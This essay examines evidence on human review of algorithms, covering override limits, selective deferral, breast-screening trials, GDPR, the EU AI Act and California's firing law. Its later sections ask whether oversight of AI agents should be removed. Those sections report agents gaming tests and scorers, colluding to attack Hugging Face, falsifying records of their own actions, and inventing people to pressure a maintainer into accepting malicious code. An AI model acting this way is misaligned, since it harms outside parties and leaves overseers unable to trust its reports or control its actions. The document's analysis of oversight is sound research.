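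When decisions are yes-or-no, a cap on how far a reviewer can adjust a prediction limits which decisions she can reverse. Suppose an algorithm flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, and she can move the risk by up to 10 points. She can reverse the decision only for people between 40% and 60%. If the percentages are accurate, a flag at 55% is wrong 45% of the time, so she needs only a little skill for more than half of her overrides to be right. A flag at 95% is wrong only 5% of the time, so she would need exceptional skill to achieve the same result. The cap limits her to the cases where overrides are most likely to be right, but it also stops her from reversing a flag at 95% when she has decisive information missing from the algorithm's data, such as that the person is in a hip cast.

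### Recording reasons and checking track records

Some agencies make staff write down a reason for each override and get a supervisor's approval. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* lists this among the measures researchers should still evaluate, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

The main argument for recording the reason for each override is that an organisation can then count how often each kind of override is right. The clinician in the second section was usually right about special facts but usually wrong when she weighed the ordinary facts differently from the formula. From her overall record, the organisation might conclude that she should never override the formula, but if it sorted her overrides by reason, it would see that she should do so only when she has noticed a special fact.

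Requiring reviewers to explain their overrides probably makes them override less often. This raises accuracy if they drop their weakest overrides first. But a reviewer who can accept a prediction with one click and has to write a paragraph to reject it may let through errors she has noticed. Requiring reasons for a random sample of the predictions she accepts would reduce this difference in effort.

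An organisation could instead let only its best reviewers override the algorithm. This is promising where skill persists, as it seemed to among the bail judges, but it takes a long record to tell skill from luck. Suppose 100 reviewers have no useful skill, and each override has a 50% chance of being right. After 50 overrides each, about 10 of the reviewers will have been right at least 60% of the time by chance, compared with about one after 150 overrides each.

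Missing outcomes make this slower still. A bail judge's record, for example, can cover only the overrides in which she released someone.

### Sending people only the cases they judge better

Selective deferral gives people only the cases in which they are likely to do better than the algorithm. For each case, the system estimates the chance that the algorithm is right and the chance that the person would be right. It sends the case to the person if the person's estimated chance is higher, and otherwise uses the algorithm's answer.

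Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are easy and 300 are hard. The table shows how many answers are right if the system can separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

| | Easy cases (700) | Hard cases (300) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 665 (95%) | 180 (60%) | 845 |
| Person alone | 595 (85%) | 210 (70%) | 805 |
| Selective deferral | 665 (model) | 210 (person) | 875 |

The person is less accurate than the model overall and, like the model, is less accurate on the hard cases, but she still adds 30 correct answers. She reads only 300 cases and never has to decide whether to overrule the model.

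A simpler system sends people the cases the algorithm is unsure about. This can lower accuracy, because people may be even worse than the algorithm at those cases. If the person above were right in only 55% of the hard cases, sending them to her would lower the number of correct predictions to 830, 15 fewer than the model gets alone.

The system also has to sort the cases well. If it missorts 20% of each kind, the person gets 140 easy cases that should have gone to the model, and the model keeps 60 hard ones that should have gone to the person. The total falls from 875 to 855. If it missorts 30% of each kind, the total falls to 845, which eliminates the gain.

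### Tests on medical images

Leibig and colleagues tested a form of selective deferral on past scans from Germany's breast-screening programme. Their AI gave each scan a score from 0 to 1, and they set two cutoffs. The AI classed scans that scored below the lower cutoff as normal and those above the upper cutoff as suspicious. A radiologist judged the scans in between without seeing the AI's output.

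This differs slightly from the rule above because the system estimated only the AI's confidence, not how well a radiologist would do on the same scan. But the researchers chose the cutoffs using the combined results of the AI and the radiologists on a separate set of scans, so the radiologists' average accuracy did affect the cutoffs.

They then tried the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two sites that the AI had not seen before.

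| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Selective deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

When the AI decided the scans it was sure about and deferred the rest to a radiologist, the two together did better on both measures than either did alone. The AI was worse than the radiologists across all the scans, but better on the ones it was sure about. It correctly cleared 63% of scans without a radiologist.

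A clinic can move the cutoffs to suit its priorities. With a less cautious lower cutoff and a stricter upper one, the AI correctly cleared 73.8% of scans, and specificity rose to 95.9%. Sensitivity was 86.8%, about the same as for a radiologist alone.

However, this was a simulation that treated the AI's confident answers as final, whereas in practice the researchers wanted radiologists to see those answers and be able to reject them. It also included only cancers that the screening programme had caught at the time, so it can't show how the system would do on cancers the programme missed. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

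PRAIM and MASAI, the two large studies of real screening in the sixth section, support directing people's attention to where it is most useful, but in both studies the AI could not clear a scan without a person looking at it.

Disagreement between an algorithm and a person can also be used to choose which cases get more attention. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and a person both read photographs of the back of the eye, and their disagreements went to arbitration. This didn't add accuracy compared with having two people read every photograph, but it took much less human reading and was about as accurate in some settings.

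### When the estimates are wrong

Selective deferral depends on its estimates of accuracy, and a change in conditions can make them wrong. Suppose the model's accuracy on the easy cases falls from 95% to 80%, while the person's stays at 85%. If the system doesn't detect the change, it will keep giving those cases to the model and get 770 right overall, fewer than the 805 the person would have got by judging every case herself. Ordinary review would at least have let her see the cases the model was getting wrong.

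An organisation can reduce this risk by having people decide a random sample of the cases that the algorithm would normally decide alone. If people start to do better than the algorithm on that sample, the estimates need updating.

The estimate of the person's accuracy can also be wrong. Leibig's simulation used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the normal mix of scans. A radiologist who read only the difficult ones all day might tire sooner or lose her sense of what a typical scan looks like. She wouldn't have to adjust to a different rate of disease, because cancer was about as common among the deferred scans as among all scans. Only a trial in which radiologists work this way can show whether they stay as accurate.

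### What the law asks for

Laws on human review rarely cover these choices in detail. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

The best-known rule of the first kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If the rule were read literally, an organisation could avoid it by having a clerk approve every automated answer. The UK's data regulator says that such rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement.

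Some guidance goes further and treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. This could make decisions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and its reviewers override 10% of its answers to show that they are independent. In 1,000 cases, the algorithm makes 50 errors, so at most 50 of the 100 overrides can be right. The rest would replace correct answers with wrong ones, so accuracy could not rise above 95%.

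Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or override their answers, and stop them. The article also aims to make those people aware of automation bias. But awareness may not help much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

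These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

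California's law on firing is more specific about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. The employer must tell the employee that a system was used and whom to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts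 AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The evidence on overrides suggests that a lot will depend on what the reviewer looks at. The law lets her use personnel files, witness interviews and the employee's own work, any of which might contain information that the software missed. But it also lets her limit her review to the data that produced the output, which would put her in the position of Goldberg's judges. When the bill's author introduced it, his office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. The final law doesn't require the check to be independent in that sense.

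The law makes it easier for review to help because the reviewer can stop a dismissal but isn't there to add new ones. If wrongly firing someone does nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping them, the reviewer's vetoes reduce harm as long as more than 10% of them are right. An employer might achieve the same thing by setting a higher cutoff for dismissal, but the law gives employers a reason to look at the individual case.

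### Should organisations have to show that review works?

Green argues that governments get the burden of proof backwards by assuming that human review makes an algorithm safe. This assumption makes it easier to adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected. In his example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no point in using a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

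He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency would first test how well they do it, beginning with cheap experiments on members of the public and then testing the staff who would use it. It would keep monitoring the staff's decisions afterwards. Without good evidence, the agency should assume that oversight doesn't work.

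Green wants evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. The hotel-review experiment would have passed the first test, which measures augmentation, even though people made the AI's answers worse. To find out whether oversight adds accuracy, the agency would also have to compare the reviewed decisions with the algorithm's own.

One reply to Green is that people need some way to contest a decision, even if review doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Someone who loses a benefit because of a mistake in a database needs to reach an official who can look at new evidence and change the result. Appeals may also be more accurate than routine review, because the person affected often knows what the algorithm got wrong. But they mostly correct errors that harm that person, since few people appeal against a mistake in their favour.

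Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey include a right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people to complain after they have been harmed, that many don't know they can complain or lack the means to, and that putting things right can take a long time.

Another reply is that someone has to be answerable for a decision, and an algorithm can't be. Green thinks human review often weakens accountability, because it shifts the blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

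An agency can keep its decisions contestable and accountable without having an official approve every answer in advance. It could let an algorithm decide the cases that the algorithm handles well, have people with real authority hear appeals, and hold its leaders responsible for the overall results. This would suit decisions that are mostly predictions. It would be less suitable where officials have to weigh conflicting aims in each case. Green would keep people in charge of those decisions and use algorithms only where research shows that they help.

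## Do these findings justify removing human oversight of advanced AI?

The evidence on overrides could support a more sweeping argument about AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The argument goes like this:

1. In the tasks that researchers have measured, people who can override an algorithm usually make its answers less accurate.
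2. The work of advanced AI is similar to those tasks in the ways that matter.
3. The purpose of oversight is accuracy.

Therefore, people should stop overseeing advanced AI.

The claim about measured tasks is fair when people have the same information as a good algorithm, although some overrides, such as managers' cuts to sales forecasts, improve accuracy. The claims that AI agents' work is similar to these tasks and that the purpose of oversight is accuracy are harder to defend.

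### Who wants people out of the loop

Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) comes close to this argument. She wants people to have a right to demand AI, and organisations to have a duty to use it, where it outperforms humans. She expects the law will sometimes have to "prohibit human intervention as a matter of fairness, welfare, and justice". For example, she supports the veto of a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, because a person who can take over might make the trucks less safe. She also points to aviation rules that let planes fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

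Lobel's proposal is narrower than the argument above. She would remove people only where AI has proved better, and she wants the comparison to cover both accuracy and how easily people can detect failures. In her aviation example, the pilots stay in the cockpit and can take back the controls.

At StrongDM, a company that makes security software, one team has the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) admits that the team's agents took shortcuts at first. For instance, a program that always answers "true" can pass a badly written test, and an agent can rewrite a test it has access to. The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the code. Language models then judge how often the software would satisfy users. The team also built copies of services such as Slack so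 it can test dangerous failures without harming anyone.

StrongDM's team therefore stopped reading code but put a lot of work into testing it. McCarthy's account shows that a company can work this way, but it doesn't show how well, because he doesn't report how many faults reach customers.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls human oversight "critical for the operation of AI agents" because their mistakes can be expensive or impossible to undo. But it accepts that people who check only an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and recommends that people supervise the agent as it works.

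In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reject "carelessly placing a human in the loop". They describe a trap in which policymakers add a person to try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. They want regulators to choose that person's job from the many possible ones. Their position is compatible with removing people who have no useful job to do.

### Is an agent's work like a risk score?

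The algorithms in most of the earlier studies made one prediction per case. Researchers could compare many of those predictions with what happened, and so tell whether a judge or a manager had made them worse. An AI agent may spend hours changing files, running programs and sending messages, and there may be no single answer to mark right or wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that developers can't list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that testing long tasks costs much more than testing single answers. So an organisation often has no reliable measure of how well an agent performs alone. Without one, it can't know whether a reviewer improves or worsens the results.

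Errors can also build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Agents correct some of their mistakes, and McCarthy thinks that models since late 2024 have tended to improve their work over a long coding task rather than ruin it. But a person who catches a mistake at step 10 may prevent errors in the next 90 steps, whereas a judge who corrects a risk score fixes only one case.

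OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that its researchers gave to agents and that would take a person four to eight hours. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that succeeded, and OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering on harder tasks. Finding out how many of the interventions were necessary would require a comparison with similar tasks that nobody interrupted. Steering an agent partway through a task is also different from overruling a finished answer, and the studies of overrides tell us little about it.

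Agents can also fail together, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

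Many of the agents that exchanged messages had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

A bail score can be wrong about a defendant, but it can't attack another organisation to look more accurate. The usual accuracy measures may not reveal this kind of failure. METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted some of the answers the agents obtained by cheating, so an agent could have been marked correct because it misbehaved.

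The incident shows that an agent can do serious harm in ways that have no equivalent in the studies of bail or medical diagnosis. It isn't evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because most of the records METR examined came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the test called for hacking.

### People checking AI-written code

Some of what agents do is closer to the tasks in those studies. Software teams usually have a second programmer read each proposed code change and either approve it or send it back. The reviewer makes this yes-or-no decision many times a week, so the findings on overrides might apply here too.

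In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that caused no obvious problem. People who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. This is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

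Researchers set these tasks, and people may check more carefully when their own product is at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for either using artificial checking tasks like these or being largely conceptual.

Programmers at work report similar problems. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Asked what had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI, 40% of respondents said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. For reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted, the figures were 47% and 19%. Almost half said code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes.

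One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem but would have caused a new fault in the view people nearly always use to read their mail. The team noticed the fault only after accepting the change.

The survey measures opinions, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Among respondents who used AI to help them review, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and only 4% thought it had made them worse. But those who used AI did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code.

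*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what reviewers did and follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that he wanted to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. By April 2026, developers were proposing about three times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

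| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number he or she approved silently roughly doubled.

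Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes once people reviewed fewer of them. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, we might expect that share to have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are some of the best evidence for relying less on human approval, because they come from real work over more than two years.

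This is still weak evidence for removing people altogether. People continued to review two thirds of the code changes, and may have skipped mostly the safer ones. The company also replaced much of the human review with AI review instead of simply dropping it. The researchers warn that counting reversals and quick bug fixes misses many defects and can't show whether code is becoming harder to maintain. They treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

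### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

People may oversee an agent for reasons that an accuracy score doesn't capture. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people can tell an agent about their preferences and circumstances, and can redirect it when they change their minds. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to let his AI reviewer run without him, because reviewing code was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A team that no longer understands its software may struggle to fix it.

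Accountability is another reason to keep human oversight. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, an organisation that works on software security, require human review of every change, both for security and so that someone is responsible. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes without understanding them may be little more than someone to blame, as Green warns about government algorithms.

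Human review can also prevent serious harm, as it may have done in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AI agents had internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code.

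The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says several cases nearly turned out worse, with the outcome "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Unlike a judge with a risk score, the maintainer had no reason to think the contributor was usually right, and could refuse a harmless change without doing much harm. If accepting malicious code is 99 times as bad as turning away a good contribution, a maintainer should refuse whenever the chance of malice is above 1%. But this is a single success, like that of the nurse who noticed the dialysis catheter, and it doesn't show how often maintainers would let such code through.

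A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth employing if she sometimes prevents a very large loss. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and the reviewer's wrong overrides add 1,000 ordinary mistakes that cost $100 each. With her $100,000 salary, she costs the company $200,000 a year. Suppose also that about once a year, one of the agent's actions will cost $10 million unless somebody stops it.

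The reviewer breaks even if she stops 2% of these disasters. If she stops 5%, she prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year and is well worth having, even though she lowers accuracy by a percentage point. If she stops only 0.5%, she prevents an average loss of $50,000 a year, and the company would be better off without her.

Someone who reviews 100,000 actions a year, only one of them disastrous, may well have less than a 2% chance of catching it, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. If the company can block most of these disasters by limiting the agent's access, the reviewer should get credit only for catching the ones that would still get through.

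This calculation is also easy to misuse, because anyone can justify almost any reviewer by imagining a large enough loss. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the reviewer breaks even by stopping one such disaster in 50,000. To rely on the calculation, an organisation would need to measure how often its reviewers notice dangerous actions, for example by planting harmless imitations among the actions they review.

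### Can people judge systems more capable than they are?

The best argument for removing human oversight is that human review will get worse as AI improves. Most bail judges couldn't improve on a simple points system. If people can't tell when a score built from a few facts is wrong, they seem even less likely to catch the mistakes of a system that knows more and works much faster than they do.

METR's investigation gives this reply some support. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word.) Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

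The researchers therefore handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR says these agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and that probably haven't all been caught. Spot checks were difficult because both the transcripts and the agents' reports on them were hard to interpret. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

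The agents that did the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

Reviewers at work face the same problem of volume. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing about 3.1 days of work for each day a person worked. A researcher who only watched agents could therefore spend about 19 minutes on each hour of the agents' work.

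If people can't judge a system's work, the case for human review is weaker, but they also can't easily establish that the system is safe or does better without them. The bail studies used court records, and a system whose answers nobody can check has no equivalent, so removing its reviewers would be a matter of trust.

Some dangerous actions are also easier to recognise than to carry out. AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They could see that something was wrong without being better hackers than the agent. This advantage may not last, since a more capable agent might leave fewer signs.

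### Approving actions and stopping systems

Oversight can mean approving an agent's individual actions or having the authority to test, pause or withdraw the whole system. The studies of overrides are about the power to change individual answers. None compares organisations that can withdraw a failing algorithm with organisations that can't.

The findings could justify ending routine approval where an agent has done better alone in realistic tests and its mistakes can't do much damage, but not giving up the authority to stop the agent. That authority matters more once nobody approves individual actions, because fewer people will see a problem as it develops. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

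A person who can stop a system doesn't have to judge each of its actions, because she can monitor test results, complaints or unusual traffic. But she can act only on problems she knows about, and in the incidents of 2026, discovering them took days.

The agents' unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, on 28 July. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, and is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

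OpenAI took longer. Its agents set up the message board on 8 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run agents in training. It then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for its latest models intended for release.

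A reviewer who had to approve each action might have stopped the agents sooner, but nobody could have reviewed the actions of tens of thousands of them. Automatic limits on their access, with a person able to shut everything down, would have been more practical. AISI and OpenAI have since tightened such limits.

The authority to pause one system may also limit total training less than it appears to. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. The total amount of training therefore hardly fell, though moving the work to less dangerous models may well have reduced the risk.

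Decisions to pause can be wrong too. A company that stops for a false alarm loses weeks of work, and one that resumes too early may repeat the accident. Researchers have measured the accuracy of overrides in bail and sales forecasting, but there is no similar record for decisions to pause, and the people who make them often work for companies that want to release the model. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned fixes from the investigation, so we can't tell from its findings whether it was safe to resume training.
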